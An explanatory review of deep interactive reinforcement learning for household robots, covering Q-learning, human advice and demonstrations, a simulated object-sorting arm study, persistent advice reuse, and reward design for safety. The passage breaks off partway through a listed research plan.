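# Deep interactive reinforcement learning for household robots: learning from human feedback, and safety in the home

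## How a robot learns by trial and error with a person guiding it

Deep interactive reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error with a person's help. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it collects. "Interactive" means that a trainer takes part, who may score the robot's actions, recommend its next move, or take over the controls for a while. The trainer is usually a person, though researchers often use a program instead. "Deep" means that the robot uses a neural network with many layers, which can learn directly from camera images.

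In 1950, Alan Turing suggested giving a machine good sense organs, then pointing things out to it and naming them, roughly as one teaches a child. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea of teaching machines this way to him. Household robots are obvious candidates for such teaching because the people in a home know where things go and how they want them handled.

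### One chore, step by step

A robot arm might have to move a mug from the kitchen table to a dish rack. Several times a second, its computer reads the camera and the joint angles, which together make up the state, *s*. The computer then picks an action, *a*, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left or closing its fingers. After each action, the robot receives a reward, *r*, which might be 1 when the mug stands in the rack and 0 otherwise. The robot learns by improving its policy, π, the rule that picks an action for each state.

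With a reward like this, nearly every action earns nothing, including the good ones. The robot therefore has to judge an action by what follows from it, and the measure for that is the discounted return:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for placing the mug on the rack adds 0.35 to the return if it comes ten steps from now and 0.12 if it comes after twenty, so the shorter route has the higher return. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward would count, and reaching for the mug would add nothing to the return.

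The action value Q(s,a) is the return that the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible from then on. A robot that knew these values would need nothing else, because it could always take the action with the highest one. It starts with guesses instead, and a common algorithm, Q-learning, corrects a guess after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

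The robot reaches state s′, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the guess moves. Suppose the robot's guess for "close the gripper" is 0.2. It closes the gripper, receives no reward, and reaches a state where its highest guess for any action is 0.5. The bracket equals 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25, so with α = 0.1 the guess rises to 0.225. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the rack to the lift, then to the grasp and the first reach.

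A robot that always took the highest-valued action would stick with the first route that worked, even if it was clumsy. To find better routes, it also has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. In the simplest method, called ε-greedy, the robot takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued one.

### Camera images and the replay buffer

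For a toy problem, the computer could keep Q in a table with one row for each state. This doesn't work for camera images, because two pictures of the same kitchen almost never match pixel for pixel, so the robot would rarely see the same state twice. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network. They fed it the last four frames of a video game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and it output one value for each possible move. Training adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between its estimate Q(s,a) and the target r + γ·max Q(s′,a′). A robot benefits from this approach because the network can generalise, giving similar values when a mug is a little further left without more training.

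Their program lowered ε, the probability of making a random move, from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and trained for ten million frames in total. It beat earlier methods on six of the seven games.

It also relied on a replay buffer, an idea that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits to Lin in 1992. The buffer stores past steps, each as a state, action, reward and next state, and the program trains on random batches drawn from it. Mnih and colleagues give several reasons for using one. Each step can serve in many updates, and random draws break up runs of nearly identical frames. A program that trains only on its latest behaviour can also get stuck, because if it currently chooses to move left, its new data all come from the left.

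Replay works only with "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen. In interactive learning, the robot can therefore store a person's actions in the same buffer as its own.

A robot arm's movements vary continuously, unlike a short list of joystick moves, so many robot systems train two components, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates values. The actor is the policy, and training makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic's estimate.

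### Why trial and error alone is a poor fit for a home

Each attempt on a physical robot takes real time, whereas losing a video game does no harm and the next game can start at once. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports that simple skills such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks took two to four hours of practice. Learning to grasp objects new to the robot took about 500,000 attempts, which seven robot arms made over a few months. The resulting policy succeeded in 86% of grasps, and another 28,000 practice grasps raised this to 96%.

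Somebody also has to put the mug back on the table before the robot can try again. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that learning stops while a robot waits for a manual reset. Ibarz and colleagues mention two experiments, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, that ended after fewer than 1,000 trials because the people doing the resets by hand developed back pain.

Exploration wears out the machine too. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that random movements left a legged robot needing its screws tightened and sometimes its motors replaced. In a home, a random movement can also knock over a hot drink and scald someone. Ibarz and colleagues protected their grasping arms with a program that rejected any movement outside the space above a bin, limited the arm's speed, and stopped it when a force sensor registered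 an impact. They concede that the geometric checks cover only what the engineers have modelled. Most of what can happen in a kitchen, such as a child reaching for a mug, is not modelled.

Simulation avoids much of this, but a policy trained there usually performs badly on the real robot unless engineers take special measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world successes, found far fewer examples of learning on the physical robot than of transfer from simulation. According to the survey, resets and safety at the time had to be either automated or handled with human help. People were therefore already involved in training to reset the robot and stop it in an emergency, apart from anything they might teach it.

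### What a person can tell the robot

Researchers use "advice" and "feedback" loosely, and Najar and Chetouani clarify the terms in their survey. Five signals recur in work on robots, differing in what the trainer has to do and in which part of the learning they normally change.

| Signal | In the mug task | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | The trainer presses "good" after the gripper closes on the handle | The reward |
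| Advice | The trainer recommends "lower the gripper" before the robot moves | The chosen action |
| Demonstration | The trainer steers the arm through the whole task while the computer records it | The stored data |
| Intervention | The trainer takes over as the mug begins to tip, and sets it upright | The chosen action and the stored data |
| Preference | The trainer watches two attempts and picks the better one | A learned model of the reward |

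Evaluative feedback is the easiest to give. It can be a button press, a spoken word or a number between −1 and 1. It also carries the least information, because a robot told that an action was bad still has to find the right one by exploring.

A person closes that gap by telling the robot which action to take. The robot can try the action and learn from the reward that follows, so it does not have to assume the advice is correct.

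A demonstration supplies a whole sequence of states and actions. A network can copy this sequence directly, or the sequence can be used to fill the replay buffer before the robot acts on its own. Demonstrating takes more effort from the trainer, and Najar and Chetouani note that people with limited autonomy may be unable to demonstrate a task or steer a robot's joints. They may also be the people who most want a robot at home, so spoken advice deserves more attention than the modest amount of information it carries would suggest.

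Interventions concentrate the person's effort where the robot fails. The robot does most of the task, the person takes over at the difficult moment, and the system stores the corrections. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that this takes less effort than full demonstrations. The method in *Res-HIL* (2026) learns from the corrective actions and also uses the timing of interventions to adjust the reward. However, an intervention can cause a mistake to be rewarded. Suppose the robot tips a mug, the person rescues it, and the mug ends up in the rack. The attempt counts as a success, and the final reward spreads backwards over all its steps, possibly including the one that tipped the mug. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating all steps of such rescued attempts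 alike.

Preferences suit goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a tidy shelf. A program fits a reward model to the trainer's choices so that preferred attempts score higher, and the robot then learns to maximise the model's score. Metz, Lindner and colleagues write this learned reward as r̂ (*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) to distinguish it from the true reward r, which the robot never sees and which may not exist for matters of taste. The gap between the two is a risk because a robot that maximises r̂ will also exploit errors in r̂.

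### Reward shaping and policy shaping

Most of the experiments with household tasks use a simpler distinction, between reward shaping and policy shaping. In reward shaping, the trainer changes the reward, so the robot learns from R′ = R + Rʰ, where R is the reward from the task and Rʰ is what the person adds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) and *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) both use "policy shaping" to mean that the trainer replaces the action the robot was about to take. Najar and Chetouani call this "decision biasing" and keep "policy shaping" for methods that change the policy itself.

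Added reward and replaced actions go wrong in different ways. Added reward changes what the robot is trying to achieve. If the trainer praises every lift of the mug, the robot can collect more praise by repeatedly putting the mug down and lifting it again than by finishing the job. Some researchers avoid this by treating praise as feedback on only the action just before it, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero for the human part of the reward. Replacing an action doesn't change the robot's goal, so bad advice leads to a poor attempt, and the low reward that follows can still teach the robot to do better, provided that the attempt broke nothing. Moreira and colleagues raise this risk of breakage as an objection to a method from computer games that lets the adviser undo a move, since a robot cannot undo breaking an object.

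One experiment, in which a simulated arm sorts objects, used policy shaping, where the trainer recommends actions. This choice was based partly on earlier findings that people who recommended actions were more accurate, kept going for longer and gave more advice per attempt than people who gave rewards. But a robot gets little experience of the alternatives if the trainer decides nearly everything, and inconsistent advice can make it perform worse than if it had learned alone.

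### Faster, better and safer are separate claims

Papers on interactive learning tend to make several claims together. *OHP-RL* (2026), for example, describes interventions as letting a robot improve beyond what the human showed it while exploration stays safe. Improvement, safety and speed are different claims, and each needs its own measurement.

Faster learning, or better sample efficiency, means that the robot reaches a given level of performance with less experience. This benefit has the most evidence. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, people corrected the learner's actions as it performed them, without a reward function, and the policies needed fewer steps than a standard deep reinforcement learning method. The tests covered two simulated problems and one real robot.

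The choice of method affects a robot's final performance, which is distinct from how fast it learns. According to *OHP-RL*, a robot that only imitates corrections is limited by their quality and coverage, while one that also learns from reward can surpass them. This limit matters in practice because people do not steer robots perfectly. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data from the start.

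The evidence is weakest for safer behaviour, partly because the usual measures do not capture it. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate 8.6% higher and 57% fewer human interventions than earlier methods. The drop in interventions mainly shows a saving in human labour, because the system hands most of them to a program that detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot out of it. A simple count of takeovers also combines cases where the robot was about to do harm with cases where it was merely stuck. The later *UniIntervene++* (2026) again measures success and the share of steps under human control. It relies on a person to override the robot as a separate safety layer, and does not test how the robot would behave without that person. Showing that a robot behaves more safely would require measures such as collisions, contact forces or near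 misses.

Ibarz and colleagues warn that even a policy trained safely can act unexpectedly, and perhaps dangerously, when it encounters something that was not in its training. They also found that tight safety constraints restrict exploration and can slow learning.

### Where the learning happens

A robot can learn before delivery, in a simulator, a laboratory or a staged home. Engineers choose the tasks, keep bystanders away and test the finished policy before the robot is sold. This can take a lot of work. One household dataset described in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) combines 531.7 hours of people steering robots with about 1,000 hours of two-handed demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers.

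Learning can also continue across a company's fleet. When robots run into trouble at work, people correct them, and the corrections become training data for the next version of the policy. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* describes this as turning errors in deployment into targeted data. Each robot may run a fixed model between updates, while the learning happens on the company's computers. The company can then test each version before release, but a fault it misses reaches every robot at once. The recordings used for training may also come from inside people's homes.

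In the most ambitious arrangement, the robot learns in the customer's home, changing its own policy in response to the people who live there. Metz and colleagues use a running example in which new owners teach a pre-trained robot where to stow things, what to avoid doing and how to use the tools in their house. They present this as a future use and do not test it. Learning at home is useful because a fixed policy cannot adapt to differences between homes or to wear in the machine. Ibarz and colleagues saw one policy's grasping success fall by 5% within 800 grasps because the gripper's fingers had degraded. But a robot that learns at home also has to explore there, without the laboratory's walled bin or trained operator, and each household ends up with a policy that nobody has tested anywhere else.

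## A simulated arm that learned to sort objects with advice from people

Engineers can use a simulator to test whether advice helps a robot learn before it learns anything in a customer's home. Moreira and colleagues did this with a robot arm that sorts objects using camera images. Each trainer chose just 100 of the arm's actions, and the advised arms collected about 60% more reward over their training than arms without advice. The experiment built on earlier work with a simpler chore, cleaning a table.

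### The table-cleaning robot

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2016), in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances*, simulated a robot that had to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. It could pick something up, put it down, move its hand to one of three places, or wipe. The shortest solution took 15 actions. The robot received a reward of 1 for finishing, −0.01 for each ordinary action, and −1 for a mistake that made the task impossible to finish, such as wiping with the cup, which might shatter. The task had only 46 states from which the robot could still succeed, so a lookup table could hold all the action values.

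The robot did badly on its own. The researchers repeated the training 100 times, and none of the runs produced a clean table in the first 400 attempts. By the thousandth attempt, the success rate had reached about 35%.

They then added a filter. A small neural network predicted the result of each action in the current state, and the robot chose only among actions that would not ruin the task. The robot came close to the 15-action minimum within 100 attempts. Its success rate was 100% because the design prevented attempts from ending in failure. To train the filter, the researchers listed the failed states by hand and took the actions leading to them from an earlier run without the filter. In a real kitchen, that earlier run could have broken many cups. *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (2024) applied such a filter to larger simulated tables. On the 6-by-1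 table, a robot without the filter failed to learn the task in 1,000 attempts, while one with it reached an average reward of 0.75.

Finally, Cruz and colleagues had a trained robot advise an untrained one that also used the filter. Advice on 30% of actions was enough to shorten the early attempts. They then had the trainer advise on half of all actions and sometimes recommend the worst one available. Learning slowed when fewer than half the recommendations were good. At every error rate they tried, the final reward was lower than for a robot with the filter and no trainer. This was a mild test of bad advice, because the filter had already removed the ruinous actions and bad advice could only waste time.

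### The sorting task

The sorting arm had to work from images, so it could not use a table of values. Six objects lay at random on a central table: a cube, a cylinder and a disk, each in red and in blue. The arm had to move each one to the correct side table for its shape and colour. Moreira and colleagues compare this to sorting clothes, where shape could stand for the type of garment and colour for whether it is clean.

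The arm had four actions: grab an object at random with a suction cup, move to the right table, move to the left table, and drop the object. Conventional software worked out the joint movements, so the arm only had to learn when to grab, where each object belonged and when to let go. Its only input was a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which a neural network turned into four numbers, one for each action.

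The arm earned 0.4 for each of the first five objects it placed correctly and 1 for the sixth, so a perfect sort earned 3. It lost 1 for putting an object on the wrong table, which also ended the attempt. Grabbing, moving and dropping six objects takes 18 actions, and the arm lost 0.01 for each step after the eighteenth.

Each arm first filled its replay buffer with 1,000 actions. Unaided arms took all of them at random, while advised arms took 900 at random and then 100 chosen by a trainer. All the arms then trained the same way for 300 attempts, exploring by the ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε. This probability started at 1 and shrank by 0.05% with each action, reaching 0.01 at around attempt 150. After every action, the program drew 128 stored steps from the buffer and adjusted the network to fit them.

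Some arms were trained by a program that had already learned the task alone. Others were trained by one of 11 people aged 16 to 24, most of whom had little experience with artificial intelligence. The researchers explained the task and its solution to each person, who then watched the simulated arm and picked actions from a menu. The arm waited as long as the person needed.

### Why 100 actions of advice are enough to help

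An arm that acts at random rarely sorts an object efficiently. It has a one in four chance of picking the right action each time, so its chance of grabbing an object, moving to the correct table and dropping it in three consecutive actions is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. It would sort all six objects without a wrong action about once in 69 billion tries.

Many wrong actions do no harm, so the problem is easier than these odds suggest. For example, an arm that moves left when it is already on the left stays there. Counting such wasted actions, an arm acting at random needs on average about four actions to grab an object, two to leave the centre and four to drop the object. It therefore places an object about every ten actions, and half the objects go on the wrong table. The 1,000 random actions should then include about 50 correct placements, which give the unaided arm plenty of examples of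 placing a single object correctly.

Complete sorts are much rarer in its buffer. Since any wrong placement ends the attempt, a random arm places all six objects correctly in only one attempt in 64 (2⁶), and it makes only about 50 attempts in 1,000 actions. The buffer will often hold no complete sort and few images of a nearly empty table. By contrast, 100 perfect recommendations add about 33 correct placements, no wrong ones and five complete sorts.

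At first, about 13 of every 128 steps drawn from the buffer for training come from the trainer. If the program discards nothing, it will replay each advised step about 90 times during the next 1,000 actions. The advice has its effect through this replay, because with ε at 1 the arm returns to random actions as soon as the advice stops. After 1,000 more actions, it still chooses about 61% of its actions at random.

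### When to spend a limited amount of advice

People lose patience, so researchers often give a trainer an advice budget, a fixed number of recommendations. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, compared several ways for a trained program to spend one. In early advising, which Moreira and colleagues later used, the trainer advises on every action from the start until the budget runs out. In importance advising, the trainer waits for states in which the choice matters. The program measures this as the gap between its highest and lowest action values:

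I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

A third method, mistake correcting, also requires the learner to announce its next action, so that the trainer can save its advice for errors.

Torrey and Taylor tried these methods on the game Pac-Man with 1,000 recommendations, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Mistake correcting consistently did better than importance advising, which did slightly better than early advising. Early advising greatly helped learners that had a simple strategy to learn, but it made no statistically significant difference for learners whose more detailed view of the game let them reach higher scores.

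Moreira and colleagues chose early advising so that they could compare people and programs fairly. It is also easy for a person to follow, since it doesn't require calculating I(s) from Q-values, which people don't have. Early advice has a further advantage in deep learning, according to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021). A network trains towards targets that it partly calculates from its own estimates, so the targets shift as it learns. Early examples that contain rewards make these targets more stable. A learner that follows its trainer for many steps in a row is also more likely to reach situations that it would rarely find by exploring.

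Early advising wastes some of the advice. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) argues that it cannot save recommendations for critical states, which matters most when the budget is small. In the sorting task, only the choice between left and right depends on what the object is, so about two thirds of the advice, even if perfect, only tells the arm to grab or drop. The arm also could not apply an old recommendation directly to a similar picture, which later methods for storing advice make possible.

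### The results

Moreira and colleagues added up the reward from all 300 attempts, with a maximum possible total of 900. They also published separate totals for three of the arms that people had trained and for one unaided arm. The last column below shows each gain over the average unaided arm.

| Trainer | Total reward | Reported gain | Gain over the unaided average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, average | 369.9 | – | – |
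| Trained program, average | 606.7 | 64% | 64% |
| People, average | 589.6 | 59% | 59% |
| Person 2 | 603.6 | 127% | 63% |
| Person 6 | 561.4 | 111% | 52% |
| Person 8 | 630.5 | 137% | 70% |
| None, single arm | 266.1 | – | −28% |

The gains of 111% to 137% are misleading because they compare each person's arm with a single unaided arm that did much worse than average. Compared with the average unaided arm, the same three people's gains were 52% to 70%, close to the result for people as a group.

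People did almost as well as the trained program. Moreira and colleagues attributed the small difference mainly to the time people needed to understand the setup and react. Person 6 gave wrong advice at first, but the arm they advised still collected far more reward than the average unaided arm. This is encouraging for household use, although all these trainers had just heard how to solve the task. People's advice is often less accurate when they have to work out a task for themselves.

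A program that performs a task well is not always the best trainer. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 programs on a version of the table-cleaning task, then used some of them as trainers. One program nearly always took the shortest route and collected a total reward of 333, but never visited some states. Another practised both routes about equally and collected −13. Learners did better with the second program as their trainer because it could also advise them when they strayed from the shortest route. Moreira and colleagues suggest that future work choose trainers this way.

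### What the gain consists of

The advice helped the arms learn sooner, but it did not make them better sorters in the end. From about attempt 150, the arms acted mainly on what they had learned, and the best rewards under all three methods fluctuated between 2.5 and 3 per attempt. Torrey and Taylor had also expected advice to speed up their own learners' progress without changing their final performance. The average difference between unaided arms and those with human trainers was 220 points, equal to the reward from 73 perfect sorts.

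The trainers' own sorting can account for very little of this. The totals seem to include the advised attempts, since Moreira and colleagues describe good and bad advice as showing up in the first rewards, but 100 perfect recommendations would earn only about 16 points. The way ε works may also explain why Person 8's arm did well at first and then got worse for a while, since it went straight from nearly perfect advice to random actions.

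The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is. Moreira and colleagues report p-values of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the trained program and 6 × 10⁻¹² for people. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if advice had no effect. These values are consistent with treating the 300 attempts under each method as independent measurements. But the attempts are not independent, because what an arm learns in one carries over to the next, and each average comes from only ten arms. A sounder test would use one total for each arm. Torrey and Taylor did something similar, comparing the areas under learning curves that were each averaged over at least 30 independent runs. The benefit in the sorting task is probably real, because all three individual results are far above the unaided average. Its size is uncertain, because the unaided arms vary widely, with one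 falling 28% below their average.

The network's design may also have limited learning. Its last layer used softmax, a function that forces the four outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The true action values in this task don't fit those limits. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, the first grab in a perfect sort is worth about 1.12, and dropping an object on the wrong table is worth −1. The network could still rank the actions correctly, and all the arms had the same design, so the comparison was fair. But a better design might have helped the unaided arms more than the advised ones, which would have reduced the gain from advice.

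### What a simulated arm leaves untested

Moreira and colleagues worked only in simulation and planned to test a physical robot later. They mention an earlier project in which a policy trained on a simulated Baxter robot failed on the real one until the researchers replaced its camera images with synthetic ones. Their simulation also didn't include people near the arm. They counted a mistake when the arm put an object on the wrong table, so their finding that advised arms made fewer mistakes is about sorting accuracy.

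In the simulation, the arm sometimes knocked one object off the table while moving another, which is why the reward often stayed below 3. The reward function had no separate penalty for this. The trainers could do little about it because they chose among four actions, while other software controlled the arm's path.

Advice also did little to reduce random movement, which is a large part of the danger when a real arm explores. Under the published schedule for ε, every arm takes about 2,000 random actions after the opening phase, with or without a trainer. Including the opening phase, the total is about 3,000 for an unaided arm and 2,900 for an advised one.

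## Storing and reusing a trainer's advice

The sorting arm acted on each recommendation only once. A person teaching a robot this way at home would have to repeat the same advice until the network had learned it. Persistent advising lets the robot store a recommendation and act on it again later. This can save the trainer a great deal of repetition, but the robot also reuses any wrong advice it has stored.

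### One recommendation for each state

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 400 states, so a table could hold one recommended action for each. A program acted as the trainer and offered advice on about 47% of steps. The advice was right about 95% of the time. Both figures came from an earlier trial with people.

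The program gave an average of 134,590 recommendations per experiment when the car discarded advice after use, but only 255 when the car stored it, because the program then never advised twice on the same state. The car also learned faster when it stored advice.

At this accuracy, about 13 of every 255 recommendations are wrong, and the car cannot detect which. In one test, a car that always followed its stored advice did well for a few attempts, then got stuck as the wrong actions accumulated. Bignold and colleagues solved this with probabilistic policy reuse. In a state with stored advice, the car followed the advice with 80% probability and otherwise used the ε-greedy rule. This probability fell by 5% with each attempt, so the car gradually relied more on its own estimates.

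### Grouping similar states

Storing advice for exact states doesn't work when a robot almost never sees the same state twice. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) tried this approach on a pole-balancing task with continuous measurements, and the learner matched a stored state only 18 times on average.

Broad-persistent advising, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2021, stores advice for groups of similar states. It first sorts a sample of states into clusters with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm places k centre points among the states, assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The researchers increased k until adding another cluster barely reduced the distances between states and their centres.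 Using 50,000 states for each task, they chose three clusters for pole balancing and four for a robot crossing a room.

When the trainer recommends an action, the robot performs it and stores it under the current state's cluster. On a later step without advice, the robot looks up its current cluster and repeats the action stored there with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% with each step. For the mountain car, the probability fell with each attempt instead.

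This schedule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The probability would fall to about 6% after 50 steps, and a single pole-balancing attempt can last 200 steps. Stored advice would therefore hardly matter after the first attempt, unless each new recommendation restarts the schedule. In the pseudocode, the robot instead repeats stored advice with probability ε, in place of a random action. Liang and Cruz also say the original method relies on the ε-greedy strategy. Under the pseudocode's rule, reuse would matter most early in training, when the robot would otherwise act at random whenever the trainer was silent.

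### Balancing a pole

In the first test, the learner pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on top of it. It earned 1 point per step, and the attempt ended if the pole tilted more than 15 degrees or the cart strayed too far from the centre. Nguyen and colleagues used three simulated trainers and ran each version five times, with 500 attempts per run. The last two columns below are estimates of the average attempt length, calculated from the published numbers of recommendations and the share of steps they accounted for.

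| Simulated trainer | Steps with advice | Correct advice | Steps per attempt, advice discarded | Steps per attempt, advice reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Realistic | 47.3% | 94.9% | 174 | 178 |
| Pessimistic | 23.7% | 47.4% | 153 | 140 |

The results with the optimistic trainer don't show whether reuse helps, because that trainer chose every action itself. With the realistic trainer, the learner reached a stable score about 100 attempts earlier when it reused advice. A later journal version, *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023), reports an average reward of 183.65 with reuse and 178.9 without it, a gain of less than 3%.

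Reuse did not reduce the trainer's work in this test. The realistic trainer gave about 41,000 recommendations when the learner discarded them and 42,000 when it stored them. The researchers kept the amount of advice the same to isolate the effect of reuse on learning.

The small gain makes sense given how coarse the clusters are. A falling pole needs a push to the left in some states and to the right in others, and three clusters are too few to separate those states. If left is correct in 60% of a cluster's states and right in the other 40%, advice given in one randomly chosen state is right for another only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even if the trainer is never wrong. Very recent advice should do better, because the pole has barely moved since. Nguyen and colleagues say they made the learner remember advice for only a few steps because there were so few clusters.

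### Why the worst trainer did harm

With the pessimistic trainer, many runs never reached a stable score, whether or not the learner reused advice, and both versions did worse than a learner with no trainer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the trainer's accuracy of 23.658%, but their table lists that figure as the trainer's frequency and gives its accuracy as 47.435%.

In pole balancing, advice that is right 47% of the time is worse than guessing, because a random choice between the two possible pushes is right half the time. The researchers got this figure by halving the accuracy found in the trial with people, who were advising on mountain car. Mountain car has three actions, so 47% accuracy beats guessing there.

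The difference from a coin toss is small, so it can't explain the whole failure. The trainer also kept advising through all 500 attempts, and the learner always obeyed new advice. Even with a perfect policy, the learner would have pushed the wrong way on about one step in eight (23.7% × 52.6%), compared with about one in forty with the realistic trainer. These wrong pushes lowered the scores directly, so the results do not show how well the learner would have balanced the pole if the trainer had stopped.

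Reusing inaccurate advice made the learner's results worse still. A learner that stores a wrong recommendation under one of three clusters can repeat the mistake in roughly a third of the situations it meets, rather than making it for only one step. This fits the estimates in the table, where reuse shortened the average attempt from 153 steps to 140. Bignold and colleagues found the same pattern in mountain car, where a learner with an equally inaccurate trainer did worse if it stored the advice.

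### Crossing a simulated room

The second test was closer to household work. A simulated robot had to cross a room to a target position without hitting obstacles. It could drive straight ahead at 3 metres per second, turn left or turn right. A neural network chose among these actions using an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels. The robot earned 1,000 points for reaching the target and lost 0.1 points for each turn. Each time it hit an obstacle, it lost 100 points and went back to the start.

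Nguyen and colleagues tested reuse only with the realistic trainer. Reusing advice stabilized the score slightly earlier, with 8,241 recommendations instead of 9,077. The journal version also reports average rewards of 616 with reuse and 451 without it, a gain of 37%.

Neither version gives the number of collisions, but the rewards allow a rough estimate if these averages cover all 500 attempts. The penalty for turning is too small to affect this estimate meaningfully. If the robot kept trying after each collision until it arrived, it hit something about four times per attempt with reuse and between five and six times without. If a collision ended the attempt, about 35% of attempts ended in one with reuse and 50% without. Reuse therefore probably reduced collisions, but the robot would still have had at least 170 of them during training.

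### How many collisions the reward tolerates

A robot that hits nine obstacles and then arrives scores 1,000 − 900 = 100, minus a little for turning, which is more than the 0 scored by a robot that never moves. Arriving without a collision still scores highest, but most households would probably prefer a robot that stays still to one that hits nine obstacles, especially if it could injure a child.

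A reward also sets how much risk the robot should take to save time. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend calculating the level of risk at which a reward makes a risky choice and a safe one equally good, then comparing that level with the risk people would accept. Most of the published driving rewards they examined failed this check and two others.

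The same check works for the room. Suppose the direct route takes 20 steps and passes through a narrow gap halfway, while a safe detour takes 30. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, arriving is worth 818 points by the direct route and 740 by the detour. If a collision ends the attempt, the robot should take the direct route whenever the chance of a collision in the gap is below about 9%. If the robot can start again after a collision, the limit rises to about 33%, because it can still collect the 1,000 points later.

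A larger penalty lowers these limits but doesn't remove them. At 1,000 points per collision, the 9% limit falls only to about 5%. The robot's touch sensors also detect contact but not its force, so brushing a curtain and running into a person at 3 metres per second receive the same penalty. Engineers can instead use constraints, which restrict the robot's behaviour regardless of how much reward it could gain.

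### Deciding where old advice applies

Liang and Cruz argue that four clusters are too few for camera images. Each image in the room task contains 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), and two images can look alike but require different actions. They replaced k-means with an encoder, a neural network that compresses the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. They trained it to predict what a skilled program would do next, so that states requiring similar actions get similar lists. The learner finds up to five stored recommendations from closely matching situations. It takes a majority vote among them, or an average if the actions are continuous, and ignores them if they differ too much.

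In pole balancing, the learner reused advice about 28,000 times with the encoder, compared with about 6,000 times with k-means, and it learned faster early on with the encoder. It had the same early advantage with a simulated four-legged walker. Later in training, scores sometimes fell in tasks with continuous actions, which Liang and Cruz attribute to averaging advice that no longer fitted. The method was still sensitive to wrong advice when the trainer's accuracy dropped to 90%.

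However, the encoder must be trained on a program that can already do the task. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the extra information in that program's actions. No such program would exist for a chore that no robot has learned yet.

If the trainer states when the advice applies, the robot doesn't have to find similar states. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) treats such rules and the clusters as two forms of advice that covers more than one state. Bignold and colleagues stored rules as a tree of exceptions, a method called ripple-down rules. For example, a trainer might tell a robot to put mugs in the cupboard and then see it put away a wet one. The robot shows the trainer the case that led to the original rule. The trainer only has to name the difference, and the robot adds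 an exception that sends wet mugs to the rack.

Rules sharply reduced the number of interactions. In mountain car, two rules (push right when moving right, and push left otherwise) worked about as well as 254 separate recommendations. In a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles, two rules worked as well as 232 recommendations. But the rules came from a program that already had them, and Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long a person would need to think of them. The simulated car also had sensors that detected obstacles on its left or right. A robot that receives only pixels would have to recognise a wet mug before it could apply a rule about one.

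A rule can also be too broad. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers gave a learner in the video game *Kangaroo* the rule that it should go up whenever it was on a ladder, and applied the rule by raising the estimated value of climbing. The learner got stuck repeatedly going down ladders to climb them again, although it had learned to play almost perfectly without the rule.

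### A proposal for household robots

Soni, Alla and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Household Robotics*, proposed combining persistent rules with deep interactive reinforcement learning for robots in the home. According to their abstract, the method speeds up training and reduces how often trainers have to repeat themselves. They planned the work in five stages:

1. Build a deep reinforcement learning environment.
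2. Add advice from a trainer.
3. Make the learner store the advice.
4. Add rules.
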